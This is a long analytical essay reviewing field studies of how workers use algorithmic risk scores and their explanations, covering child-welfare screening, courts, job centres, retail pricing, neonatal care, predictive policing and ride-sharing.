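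The three studies probably cover three different counties. Grimon and Mills describe Douglas County's tool as an earlier one and say the Fitzpatrick trial took place at a different agency. The county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied introduced its tool more than a year after the Grimon and Mills trial began. About 17 percent of the children in its data were Black, compared with about 4 percent in that trial. But the three tools are closely related and come from the same developers, so the studies are better evidence about one design than about risk scores in general.

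The smaller effects don't contradict the better trial. Haim and Vaithianathan mainly measured how many families the teams investigated and by which route, and had no hospital records. In the Grimon and Mills trial, the number of investigations did not change either, and the benefit came from choosing different families, which a study that counted only investigations would have missed.

The fading is a more serious concern. Workers in the western county may have learned from the score and started applying those lessons to every report, or they may have begun reading it out without thinking. The model may also have become less accurate. A 2019 evaluation by two Stanford researchers for Allegheny County found that the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate, though this early gain also partly faded. The tool may also have made decisions to close reports slightly less accurate.

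Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that an agency could counter this with a default that would require teams to explain in writing why they were closing a high-scoring report. They point out that the score predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did. But the developers had trained the model to predict removals, and the staff were deciding something else. The hospital results from the other county are better evidence about children's safety, and they suggest that a default would add little where teams already use the score well. A default may still help where teams have stopped paying attention to the score.

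### Judges who depart from risk scores

Evidence from the courts is less favourable to overrides. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews studies of risk scores in bail hearings. These studies found that the scores reduced the number of people jailed before trial by much less than supporters had hoped, or not at all, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the scores.

Albright studied Kentucky's bail decisions in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). According to the summary in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the gap in jailing between Black and white defendants widened after judges began receiving scores, partly because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Albright's later work found that lenient recommendations made bail judges more lenient.

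This is nearly the reverse of what happened in Allegheny County, where workers mostly narrowed the gap by declining to investigate Black families with high scores. A low score in a bail hearing favours the defendant, so judges who overrode low scores treated some Black defendants more harshly than the scores suggested.

Other courts may differ. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe mixed results from the few studies of whether algorithms widen disparities compared with people deciding alone. They cite Albright's study and work by Stevenson and Doleac.

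People may also correct mistakes more readily in one direction. A study of Maryland's courts, also summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined cases where someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high but, for violent offences, were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly too low. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, departed most clearly from scores that were too low. Each group seems to have resisted the error it worried about more, which was harsh punishment for the judges and an overlooked child for the screeners.

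The comparison between judges and child-welfare workers is limited because a judge usually decides alone, while the Colorado teams had to agree. Grimon and Mills found that access to the score reduced some disparities more in larger teams, although team size was not randomly assigned. Having to persuade four colleagues may discourage a worker from overriding a score based on a vague impression of the family, but no study has tested this directly.

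### When overrides help

Workers are most likely to improve on a score when they know something relevant that the model lacks or has wrong, and can check it. Allegheny's screeners had correct records that the software was misreading, and the Colorado teams had the allegation, which the model lacked. A general feeling that a family is better or worse than its score suggests is a much weaker reason to override it. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues found that workers in Douglas County often explained away unwelcome scores, but the study's transcripts contain no evidence that this made children safer.

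Knowing what the score leaves out also helps workers. At the end of the Grimon and Mills trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the score summarised a family's history and did not cover every kind of risk. Many of Douglas County's caseworkers wrongly believed that it included parents' criminal records. A caseworker who believes this may discount a high score because she attributes it to an old conviction, or overlook a recent arrest because she assumes the score already reflects it. General training can correct this mistake without explanations of individual scores.

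Agencies should be careful about pressing staff to override less. Some of Allegheny's workers accepted scores they disagreed with because they sensed an unofficial limit on overrides, and such pressure discourages good overrides as well as bad ones. An agency can't tell from the override rate alone whether its overrides are good or bad. If supervisors close a third of high-risk reports without a visit, they may be sparing those families a pointless visit or leaving the children in danger.

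To find out whether overrides improve decisions, an agency has to track what happens to the children afterwards. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that, before the tool, Allegheny's screeners never learned what happened to the families they had screened in or out, so they had little chance to improve. A county could link the high-scoring reports it closed to hospital records, as the Colorado trial did, and examine the results separately for Black and white children. If these children go to hospital with injuries about as often as other children, the overrides are probably sound. If they go far more often, the county should reread the reasons its supervisors recorded and see which ones are repeatedly wrong.

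## What happens when a working tool gains or loses an explanation?

The child-welfare trials compared teams that could see a score with teams that could not, and neither group saw an explanation for it. To find out what an explanation adds, an organisation has to keep the tool running and change only the explanation, which rarely happens. Field experiments of any kind are a minority even in research on how people work with algorithms. *Management Science* accepted 39 papers for an issue on the subject, and *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* lists only eight that used field experiments.

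Portugal's public employment service, the fashion group Tapestry and the clothing chain Zara have all changed what workers saw in a tool they were already using. The Portuguese change comes closest to isolating the effect of an explanation, because Tapestry changed the model at the same time and Zara changed the screen for everyone at once.

### Six reasons on a counsellor's screen

People who lose their jobs in Portugal must register at a job centre to receive financial support. A counsellor rates each person's risk of long-term unemployment (a year or more out of work involuntarily) as low, medium or high. *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment* is an early proposal for a tool to help with this. The risk score would be one of several things a counsellor considers when drafting a personal plan with the jobseeker.

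*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of such a tool in six job centres from October 2019 to June 2020. The software gave every counsellor a rating and the probability behind it. In three randomly chosen centres, it also showed the 79 counsellors six factors behind the rating, while the 77 counsellors in the other three centres saw no factors. Counsellors could keep or replace the rating, and then scored their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

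The model used 95 facts about the jobseeker and the job centre. The software picked out six using SHAP, a method based on game theory that divides credit for a prediction among the facts. In an invented example, the average jobseeker's risk is 40 percent. Adding only a woman's age raises the estimate to 55, adding only her degree raises it to 50, and adding both raises it to 60. Her age adds 15 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 12.5. Her degree gets 7.5, and the two together account for the 20-point rise. With more facts, SHAP averages each fact's contribution over every possible order.

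For a high rating, the screen listed the six factors that had raised the risk most. For a low rating, it listed the six that had lowered it most, and for a medium rating, three of each. The list was short and counsellors saw it before they decided, which is close to what designers of workplace software recommend. Screeners in Colorado had liked a similar list.

Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues found in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (2021) that the list slightly increased counsellors' confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions. Their quantitative and qualitative analysis describes an interplay of trust, aversion to algorithms and the counsellors' own rules of thumb. The same group's earlier article, *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (2020), examined whether counsellors stayed attached to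 the decision or distanced themselves from it, and found that a public agency could not easily gain the promised benefits of data-driven decisions.

### When a reason contradicts the counsellor

The effect was small on average but larger in cases where the model's use of a fact conflicted with counsellors' view of it. A college degree tended to raise the model's risk rating. Counsellors evidently thought a degree meant lower risk, because those who weren't shown the model's reasons often lowered graduates' ratings. When the screen listed a degree as a reason for a high rating, counsellors could see the conflict.

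Wan and colleagues examined 5,728 cases that the model had rated high. They counted a final rating of high as correct if the person stayed unemployed for a year, and a lower rating as correct if the person did not. Counsellors who saw the six main factors were less accurate than those who did not, by about 3.5 percentage points when a degree was not among the factors and by about 14 points when it was.

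Wan and colleagues argue that the list drew counsellors' attention to the degree and away from the other items. In their simplified summary of the model, having a degree counted for about a quarter as much as being over 56, and about a ninth as much as receiving a social integration subsidy. A counsellor who lowered a rating because the jobseeker had a degree may therefore have been reacting to one of the factors that contributed less to it.

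Most of the loss in accuracy came from cases where counsellors changed the rating. Adding up the coefficients in the study's regression suggests that, when a degree was among the main factors, changed ratings were about 19 points less accurate if the counsellor had seen the list, and unchanged ratings were about 7 points less accurate. These two figures are less reliable than the overall one, because the list may also have affected which ratings counsellors changed.

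Caseworkers in Douglas County explained away surprising scores even though the tool didn't list reasons for them. The Portuguese result suggests that a list of reasons can make scores easier to explain away by giving people something specific to reject.

The list also affected counsellors' confidence in ways that had little to do with accuracy. When the list included a degree and counsellors kept the high rating, their confidence rose by about 0.17 points on the five-point scale. When they changed the rating, their confidence was, by the same calculation, only about 0.06 points lower than without the list, although their decisions were much less accurate.

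Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) found a similar pattern in an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*. They identified the facts that most influenced counsellors' ratings and checked how many appeared among the six listed factors. Seeing the list raised confidence by 0.28 points more when at least four matched than when none did. But that difference was only 0.03 when the comparison group also included cases with one or two matches. The researchers inferred beliefs from ratings the counsellors gave after seeing the model's, so some of those beliefs may have come from the model.

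The experiment covered thousands of cases, but it has a statistical weakness because it randomly assigned whole centres, and there were only six. There are 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even if the list had no effect, the three chosen centres would have the worst results of any possible three about one time in 20. The result about degrees is less exposed to this problem because it also compares different kinds of case within each centre. Still, one centre's counsellors may have judged graduates differently from another's.

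The pandemic is another reason for caution. Final ratings in these high-risk cases were about 8 points more accurate in early 2020 than in late 2019, probably because many people could not find work and more of the model's high ratings proved correct. Counsellors' optimism about graduates might have been more accurate in an ordinary year.

Counsellors received no feedback on whether their ratings turned out to be right. Wan and colleagues suggest giving them this feedback, along with information about how the model was trained and why it might associate a degree with longer unemployment.

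### A simple rule at Tapestry

Allocators at Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, decide how many of each product to send to each store, trying to avoid both shortages and unsold stock. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment comparing how allocators used two algorithms.

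For half of the decisions, the advice came from a rule that anybody could follow. According to MIT Sloan's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, it was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For example, suppose a store sold 10, 12 and 17 bags, and the rule gave those weeks weights of 20, 30 and 50 percent (invented figures). It would recommend:

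0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 17 = 14.1, or about 14 bags

For the other half, the advice came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and information about promotions and holidays. Allocators could not trace how it reached a number, but they accepted its advice more often than the simple rule's and performed better with it. Where the two algorithms were about equally good, overruling the simple rule led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue.

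To find out why, the researchers conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of them allocators. When the simple rule gave a surprising number, allocators looked for the cause and came up with a story. In the invented example, an allocator might decide that one customer had bought five bags last week, cut the order to 10, and see the store run out. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". Because the allocators understood the arithmetic, they thought they also understood what was driving sales. With the complex model, they had no steps to dispute.

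They also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the complex model. DeStefano et al. think this reassured them when they were unsure. MIT Sloan quotes the researchers as attributing the result to the combination of colleagues' involvement and nobody being able to interrogate the model.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of an explanation because the algorithms differed in how readable they were, how much data they used and who had helped to build them. Allocators may also have thought that a three-week average was too crude for the job, a reasonable concern just before a holiday. The study is good evidence that people don't necessarily follow a rule because they can understand it, but much weaker evidence that explaining a complex model would make people follow it less. To test that, Tapestry could have given every allocator the complex model's advice and shown the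 reasons to a random half.

Hiding a tool's workings doesn't reliably prevent troubleshooting either, as the guesswork of Allegheny's screeners showed.

### Last year's figure at Zara

Zara holds clearance sales at the end of each season, usually for 10 to 12 weeks. One manager for each country decides every week how far to cut prices. Since 2008 the company has had software that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes a controlled field experiment with the software in all of Zara's Belgian and Irish stores. The 2008 pilot increased clearance revenue by 5.8 percent.

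Zara expected managers to follow the recommendations willingly because their bonuses rose with revenue, but many did not. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found in *Believing in Analytics* that in the winter of 2010 managers followed 61 percent of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4 percent in countries where a franchise ran them. Managers often cut prices that the software had recommended leaving unchanged. The median price cut they chose was 19.9 percent, while the median recommendation was no cut.

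The managers were still using an old rule of thumb: cut the price if the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. This intuitive rule can reduce revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left and can sell 60 of them at €50 or all 100 at €25. The higher price brings in €3,000 and the lower one €2,500, so the shop earns more by leaving 40 coats unsold. In the real data, each extra week that the stock was likely to last made a manager about one percentage point more likely to reject the recommended price.

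The software already let managers change a price and see the revenue forecast recalculated, the kind of feature Allegheny's workers had unanimously wanted in their own tool. The feature evidently did not persuade most franchise managers to give up the old rule.

The software was designed to maximise clearance revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have brought in at regular prices. If the 100 coats had regularly cost €80 each, selling 60 at €50 would give 3,000 ÷ 8,000, or 37.5 percent. In summer 2011 Zara added this figure to the screen, with no clear effect on whether managers followed the advice.

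In summer 2012, Zara began showing managers last year's figure for the same manager, week and type of product beside the current one, so they could see whether the current figure was good or bad. The rate at which franchise managers followed the recommendations then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the rate for managers in countries where Zara owned the stores.

This is encouraging for designers, because the change came from adding one number that managers could interpret. But Zara changed the screen for everyone at the same time, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used the managers of Zara's own stores as a comparison group, although these managers had helped to improve the software and worked together at headquarters. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they had begun to consider the revenue figure before it appeared on the screen, and they too followed the advice slightly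 more often afterwards. Something else that affected only franchises in 2012 could have produced part of the difference between the two groups.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that the new number did more than remind franchise managers that the software existed, since the 2011 change should have done that too. They also found that the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the advice least increased their use by about 15 points, while the quarter who had followed it most reduced theirs by almost 5. Some of that contrast may come from ordinary fluctuation, because people with an unusually low or high rate in one season tend to move towards the average in the next, but this can't explain the rise in the overall average.

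Managers could tell from the new number what the software was for, but not the reason for any particular price. The number may also have put pressure on them. A manager who sees she is behind last year's result has a personal reason to try something different, and she might expect her employer to notice the gap too.

In 2010, each additional price category gave managers more decisions to make. It made managers of Zara's own stores 2.6 points more likely to depart from the recommendations and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. A heavy workload can apparently lead people either to return to an old habit or to leave the decisions to the software, so it is hard to predict how lack of time will affect their use of advice.

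### What the changes did

| Setting | Change | Effect on use of the advice | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese job centres, 2019–20 | Six factors listed with each rating | Slightly more confidence in the final rating | Negligible overall; less accurate in high-risk cases, especially where a degree was listed |
| Tapestry | Readable rule in place of a complex model | Allocators accepted less of the advice | More empty shelves, lower sales and revenue |
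| Zara, 2011 | Revenue figure added | No clear change | No separate estimate |
| Zara, 2012 | Last year's revenue figure added | Up about 9.5 points among franchise managers | Revenue measure had improved by 2013, cause uncertain |

The Portuguese result is hard for designers to explain, because the list was short and well placed but still did not improve decisions. They could fairly reply that it described the model when counsellors needed information about the jobseeker. The result at Zara supports designers' claim that people respond to information in terms they already use. The result at Tapestry gives some support to researchers' view that colleagues matter more than displayed reasons. None of the changes tests the view that officials use explanations to protect themselves from blame, because no employer varied who was accountable for a decision.

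Some newer trials have tested a whole tool, which makes it hard to tell what its explanations contribute. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomized experiment with nearly 6,000 shoppers for the grocery-delivery company Instacart. AI guidance improved the shoppers' productivity and service quality, and their experience affected how much they benefited. The trials of AI Consult in Nairobi also tested the tool as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of its explanations either.

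The effect of explanations alone would be easy to test in tools built on language models, because the software writes the rationale separately for each case. Penda Health could show the same red alert with its rationale in a random half of visits and without it in the rest, then compare what clinical officers did and how patients fared.

### When following advice is a gain

Zara wanted managers to follow its software's advice more often, and Tapestry's results looked better where allocators followed Tapestry's software more often. But doing so improves decisions only if the advice is better than what the worker would otherwise have chosen.

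What matters is who is right when the two disagree. Suppose the question is yes or no, so that one of them must be right. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the advice is right, and *f* the share in which the worker follows it, without any skill at telling good advice from bad. The share of correct decisions is then:

*f* × *q* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *q*)

Following more of the advice raises this number only if *q* is above one half. In 100 disagreements, the results would be:

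| | Worker follows 40 times | Worker follows 70 times |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right in 60 | 48 correct decisions | 54 correct decisions |
| Advice is right in 40 | 52 correct decisions | 46 correct decisions |

A tool's overall accuracy isn't enough to determine which row applies. A tool can be right in 90 percent of cases and still be wrong in most disagreements, if the worker agrees with it in the easy cases and objects mainly when it has made a mistake.

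Choosing well when to follow advice matters even more than how often people follow it. Suppose the advice is right in 60 of the 100 disagreements, and a worker follows it in 40 of those 60 and rejects it in the other 60 disagreements. She makes 80 correct decisions, far more than a colleague who follows the advice 70 times at random. If an explanation led her to do the same as her colleague, she would follow the advice more often but make worse decisions.

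Zara's pilot gave the company good reason to think that the tool's recommendations were better on average than managers' usual choices. In Portugal, whether the tool's ratings were better than counsellors' changes seems to depend on the case. When counsellors saw no reasons and a degree was not a main factor, the ratings they changed were correct about 43 percentage points less often than the ratings they kept. For more than half of the changes to be correct, over 93 percent of the kept ratings would have to be correct, which is unlikely for predictions of unemployment. The counsellors would probably have done better to leave those ratings alone.

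Where a degree was a main factor, the gap was only about 16 points, so these counsellors' changes may have been right nearly as often as wrong, and their belief about graduates was not clearly unreasonable. The gap was almost 28 points among counsellors who saw the six factors.

Studies of other workplaces show why an employer shouldn't assume that its tool's predictions are better than its staff's judgement. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, found that counsellors in Flanders, Belgium, appeared to have valuable private information about jobseekers. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts by selectively overriding a model when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but could do harm when they overrode it in response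 to pressure from stakeholders.

On its own, a rise in acceptance of the software's advice from 46 to 56 percent could mean that managers are making fewer mistakes of their own or that they are catching fewer of the software's. An employer can find out which by asking managers to record their own choice before they see the advice, and later checking both the choice and the advice against what happened.

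## Is justifying a decision to others a proper use of an explanation?

A screener might send a report to investigation because the caller sounded frightened, but write on the form that the risk score was 17. The caller's voice is the producing reason, which led to the decision, and the score is the stated reason, which the screener gives for it. The two are often the same. When they differ, the screener isn't necessarily lying, because people can misjudge what influenced them and a form may have no place to record how a caller sounded.

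If explanations exist to help people decide, a worker who uses one only to defend a decision she has already made is misusing it. But officials owe people reasons, and a family can fairly complain if nobody will tell them why an investigator has come to their home. Whether justification is a proper use depends on who is asking for the reasons and what they can do with them.

A colleague who needs persuading can still change the decision, and knows the work well enough to object. A supervisor or anyone else who reads the file mostly checks that the worker followed the rules. An inquiry or a court reviews the decision later, already knowing how the case turned out. The person affected knows things nobody in the office does, but is usually the last to hear the reason and gets the shortest version of it.

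### Persuading colleagues in neonatal intensive care

Signs that would worry a doctor in an older patient are often normal in a premature baby, so infections are hard to spot. *Predictive data and experiential knowledge in the neonatal intensive care unit* (Maiers, 2017) describes a year of observing and interviewing the developers of a predictive tool and the doctors and nurses who used it. The tool, which Maiers calls Horizon, estimates how likely a baby is to develop an infection within 24 hours. The score runs from 1 to 7, according to her *Decoding Risk* (2016), a conference paper based on eight months in the unit, 60 hours of observation and 11 interviews.

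The developers meant Horizon as an early warning, but staff more often used it to check a suspicion they already had, such as a nurse's feeling that a baby wasn't acting like itself. Doctors took such feelings seriously and asked nurses and even parents for their opinions, but they wanted something measurable before making a diagnosis. "We're very numbers oriented," a nurse practitioner told Maiers. A high score gave a worried nurse a number to go with the hunch, and staff would then start antibiotics. If the score was low, they might decide not to treat.

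One clinician told Maiers about a baby whose stomach still held most of its last feed. The fluid looked bloody, and the belly was rounder and firmer than it had been three hours earlier. The clinician told a colleague that something was wrong, then went home. The next morning a nurse explained that the night team had tested the baby for sepsis because the Horizon score had spiked and the baby's temperature had started to rise. The nurse's explanation left out the feeding problem, which may also have influenced the decision, but the account doesn't show how much each sign contributed.

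Staff also used their knowledge of a baby to argue against reacting to a raised score. A nurse new to a baby might be alarmed by a 3, and a colleague would reply that the score "goes to 3 every night" and would come down again. This is a good kind of reason to give a colleague because anyone can look up the previous nights' scores, but it can still be wrong. Another clinician remembered babies who deteriorated after staff attributed a raised score to something else, or disregarded it because it had been high for days. In hindsight the score looked like a warning, and investigators would probably see it that way too.

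Maiers argues that the score helped clinicians convince "not only others, but also themselves" that a baby was ill. If so, a score that a nurse cites to persuade a doctor may also settle the nurse's own doubts. This seems a legitimate use, much like when the Duke nurses relayed sepsis scores along with details from the patient's chart. Maiers did not measure whether using the score this way led to better treatment.

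A score is less useful as a reason for a decision when people disagree about how to respond to it. *The Honest Problem*, a 2026 blog post by a researcher who works on predicting infections in newborns, discusses HeRO, a commercial monitor backed by a published trial. According to the post, neonatologists still disagree about what to do when the HeRO score rises. They might order one blood test, two or none, start antibiotics, or wait. A doctor could cite the same rising score in support of most of these choices, so a colleague who hears only that the score rose learns little about why the doctor chose one of them.

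### What intelligence officers told Dutch police managers

Dutch police managers had less chance to question the reasons they heard. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports on an ethnography of software that predicts where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft will happen. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) gives a longer account of the same fieldwork. Between October 2016 and April 2019, Waardenburg observed intelligence officers at a station in a large city for 565 hours, including 47 management meetings, and held 33 formal interviews with officers, managers and the software's developers.

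The Crime Anticipation System divides the country into small squares. Every week it estimates the chance of a crime in each square from 47 variables, such as the time since the last burglary and the average house price. It colours the riskier squares on a map but doesn't show why they are riskier. Police managers hardly looked at the map, so intelligence officers, back-office staff who had previously searched databases for their colleagues, had to interpret it. After a trial in 2015, evaluators from the police academy recommended that these officers explain why the software had predicted each crime. The data scientists who built the software agreed, and assumed that the officers could do this without knowing how it worked.

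At first the officers copied out the predictions, which meant choosing a time slot from a menu 168 times for each weekly list. Managers found the lists too long and too vague. The officers then asked the data scientists for a way to see which variables had made a square red, and one said that even the top three variables would help. Another said that police should patrol a square if it was red because of past burglaries, but should warn residents to improve their locks if it was red because they were well off.

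The data scientists replied that the patterns were too complex to display, and sent a list of all the variables. That answer is not very convincing, because the model was a logistic regression and software could have listed the variables that added most to each prediction, as it could for Allegheny's tool. Waardenburg considers the model opaque in practice, even to its developers, because of the amount of data and the number of predictions. But the organisation seems to have been at least as much of an obstacle as the mathematics. The data scientists worked in a different building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year, and saw no need for the officers to understand the model.

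The officers therefore looked for reasons in police records and asked patrol officers about locks, street lighting and parking. They began adding their own explanations to the predictions, such as outdated locks, student housing or a nearby rehabilitation centre for former prisoners. Sometimes they named a suspect who had been active in the area, because a manager had said that predictions would make more sense if the officers "dared to add suspects".

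The most troubling part of the practice was that the officers' explanations named individual suspects, even though the police had kept data about individuals out of the model to prevent profiling. The named suspect might have had nothing to do with why the square was red, but a patrol officer who read the note could easily have thought that the software had linked that person to a future burglary.

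Managers also wanted less to read. The officers cut the list from an average of 28 time slots to five and from 56 locations to two, and deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as burglaries where none had happened the week before. Managers liked the result and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47 percent in a year, and the station won a national award. Managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, although the lists they read were partly the officers' own work. Waardenburg points out that burglary may have fallen for unrelated reasons, such as criminals moving into cybercrime.

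The officers eventually stopped relying on the predictions. They had a local IT desk build an Excel-based tool that sorted past police reports but made no predictions, and they based their advice on that. One officer said that they would "already see the problem" and then check whether the software supported their judgment. Later they stopped mentioning the software and put each piece of advice on a single slide with no source. The head of intelligence told them not to tell the managers which tools they used. Waardenburg watched managers look at their phones during the explanations and then mostly send police where the officers advised.

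The officers' judgment may have been better than the software's. They noticed that it predicted car break-ins in a place where cars were not allowed, although a data scientist insisted that it was a parking area. They also worked out that when a house had been burgled at an unknown time between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., the software apparently counted the burglary as happening at 8 a.m. But the study did not compare the two sets of advice against later crimes. The managers could not compare them either, because they didn't know that the officers had replaced the software's advice with their own.

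### Judges and a box that said "Additional Information"

A tool's output can also be useless as a justification, as Pennsylvania's sentencing tool shows. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Dasha Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The tool scores defendants from 0 to 18 by adding up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, then classes their risk of being convicted again as low, typical or high.

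Judges never see the total. The commission had planned to show it, but it received more than 100 public submissions, most of them strongly negative, and gradually removed the most controversial parts of its proposal. In the final version, a small text box on the sentencing form contains "Additional Information" if the defendant is low or high risk and "NA" if the risk is typical. "Additional Information" is a recommendation that the judge find out more, usually by ordering a background report on the defendant, which might support a sentence other than prison.

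Thirteen of the fifteen judges did not regularly consult the box. The other two did, but could not remember a case where it had affected whether they ordered a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where it was on the form. One did not believe their county used such a tool, and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. Only 17 percent of the judges she approached took part, and they were probably more interested in risk tools than most, so judges in general may have paid the box even less attention.

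These judges evidently found no use for the box, probably because it offered them no protection. If officials cited whatever official output was available to protect themselves, the judges should have found some use for it. The box concerned whether to order a report, and judges had settled habits about that. It did not support a lenient sentence or a harsh one, so a judge could hardly cite it when someone questioned a sentence. The bail judges Albright studied, by contrast, had a recommendation they could cite.

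The box could also mislead people. One judge observed that people knew it came from a risk tool, so "Additional Information" might make them worry about how dangerous the defendant was. If the tool had rated the defendant low-risk, that worry would contradict its finding. The commission removed the score partly to protect defendants from bias, but this also keeps them from challenging it, because nobody in the courtroom has seen it.

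Some judges thought about how they would explain their decisions to the defendant. A report can take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep someone in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". Others wanted more information about the tool, and one said, "Show me the math." *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (2025) examines the same tool and describes a continuing tension between predicting risk and treating each defendant as an individual. A judge who can't explain how the tool reached its result will find it hard to resolve that tension for the person being sentenced.

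Judges won't necessarily act on a clearer output. In Virginia, nonviolent offenders who score low on a risk tool become eligible for a sentence other than prison or jail. *Judging Risk* found that 42 percent of eligible offenders received such a sentence, and that the rate varied very widely between judges. Some of those offenders would presumably have received one anyway, so the 42 percent doesn't show how often the score led to the sentence, even if judges cited it every time.

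### Drivers who have to answer passengers

A person affected by a decision often asks whoever is nearest to explain it. For *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers at Shucle, a shared-ride service in South Korea run by Hyundai Motor Group. Software decides which passengers share a vehicle, what route it takes and who gets off first, and can change the plan during a ride. The software is designed to serve all the passengers efficiently, so a detour that makes sense for the group may make one of them late.

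The drivers carry out these decisions rather than making them, so Shucle's software is not a decision support tool in the usual sense. But the drivers are the ones who are asked to explain the decisions. They had little training in how the software chose a route and could not see why it had chosen one, so they made up explanations from what they could see and what they had learned on the job. One would say that the route had changed because another passenger had joined, another explained that the service carries several people at once and adjusts its routes, and a third said that this was the most efficient route overall.

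These explanations differ in how far a passenger can check them. A passenger who is told that someone else has joined the ride can see whether anybody gets on. A passenger can't check whether a route is the most efficient overall, and the driver probably can't either. The general remark about shared rides is true but applies equally to any detour, so it doesn't explain this one.

Drivers felt they had to say something because passengers might blame them if they had no convincing answer, and passenger ratings counted towards drivers' evaluations. "I apologize like I'm the one who's late," one said. Some took shortcuts or let people off near the official stop, and one admitted to speeding to make up time. The software's logs could show that a driver had left the route, but not why, so a driver who was helping a passenger could appear to be ignoring instructions.

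Sohn and colleagues conducted interviews of 40 to 60 minutes but did no observation, and they did not ask passengers whether the explanations satisfied them. The study is good evidence that workers will supply reasons when a system gives them none. It can't show how often those reasons were wrong, because the researchers did not compare them with the software's records.

### When a stated reason helps

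A stated reason gives other people something to check, such as a baby's earlier scores or whether a father is in jail. It also commits the person who gives it to treating similar cases the same way. A county that closes one family's report because a conviction is ten years old will have to explain itself if it then investigates another family because of an equally old conviction.

For some purposes it doesn't matter much whether the stated reason came before the decision. Scientists judge a theory by the evidence for it, even if the idea came to somebody in a dream. Similarly, a doctor may order a test on a hunch and find good grounds for it a minute later. If those grounds would justify the test for any similar patient, the patient is no worse off.

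The argument fails when people choose their evidence to suit the decision. The Dutch officers, for example, could check a problem they had already noticed against a map with dozens of predictions on it. In an invented case, the software flags 20 of a district's 100 areas each week, and an officer already has three areas in mind. If the software picked its areas at random, the chance that it would flag at least one of the officer's three would be about:

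1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.49

An officer who mentions the software only when it agrees could therefore cite it in about half of all weeks, even if it were worthless. Managers would never hear about the disagreements, so the officer's advice would sound more certain than it would without the software, with no better evidence behind it.

A score can also shield workers from blame. Sohn and colleagues cite research on shop cashiers who blamed the self-checkout machines when customers became annoyed. This can be fair, since a cashier did not choose the machine and a Shucle driver did not choose the detour. It is less fair when a screener had the discretion to close a report but tells the family that the score required a visit. The same concern can affect the decision itself, as when a team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision because of the score.

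Recording a score without using it (symbolic compliance) does less harm to the decision, but someone who later reads the file may credit or blame the tool for the outcome.

Justifying a decision to others is a proper use of an explanation if the stated reason either helped produce the decision or would have justified it on its own, and if the audience can check that reason. The neonatal nurses' use of the score mostly meets this standard. The Dutch officers' advice does not, however good it was, because the managers could not check where it came from.

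### One invented referral, four accounts

The following referral is invented. A school nurse calls a county hotline about a nine-year-old boy who has come to school three times in two weeks without his asthma inhaler. She adds that he said he isn't allowed to phone his mother at night. The screener thinks the missing inhaler alone would not justify a visit, but the remark about the phone bothers her, and she decides somebody should visit. She then opens the risk score, which is 17 out of 20. The screen lists four earlier reports and a jail term the mother served six years ago.

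| Audience | What they are told (invented) | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague who would close the report | "He says he can't ring his mum at night. And it's a 17." | Very little |
| The supervisor, reading the file | "Possible medical neglect. Four earlier reports. Score 17." | The remark about the phone |
| A court, eight months later | "The screener considered the score together with all available information." | Which information decided it |
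| The mother, at her front door | "Somebody was worried about his inhaler." | The remark and the score |

Each account is true, and each suits its audience in some way. The colleague needs the detail that might change her mind. The supervisor needs to see that the screener ran the tool and considered the family's history. The county's lawyer wants a sentence that is hard to attack, and the investigator wants the mother to let her in.

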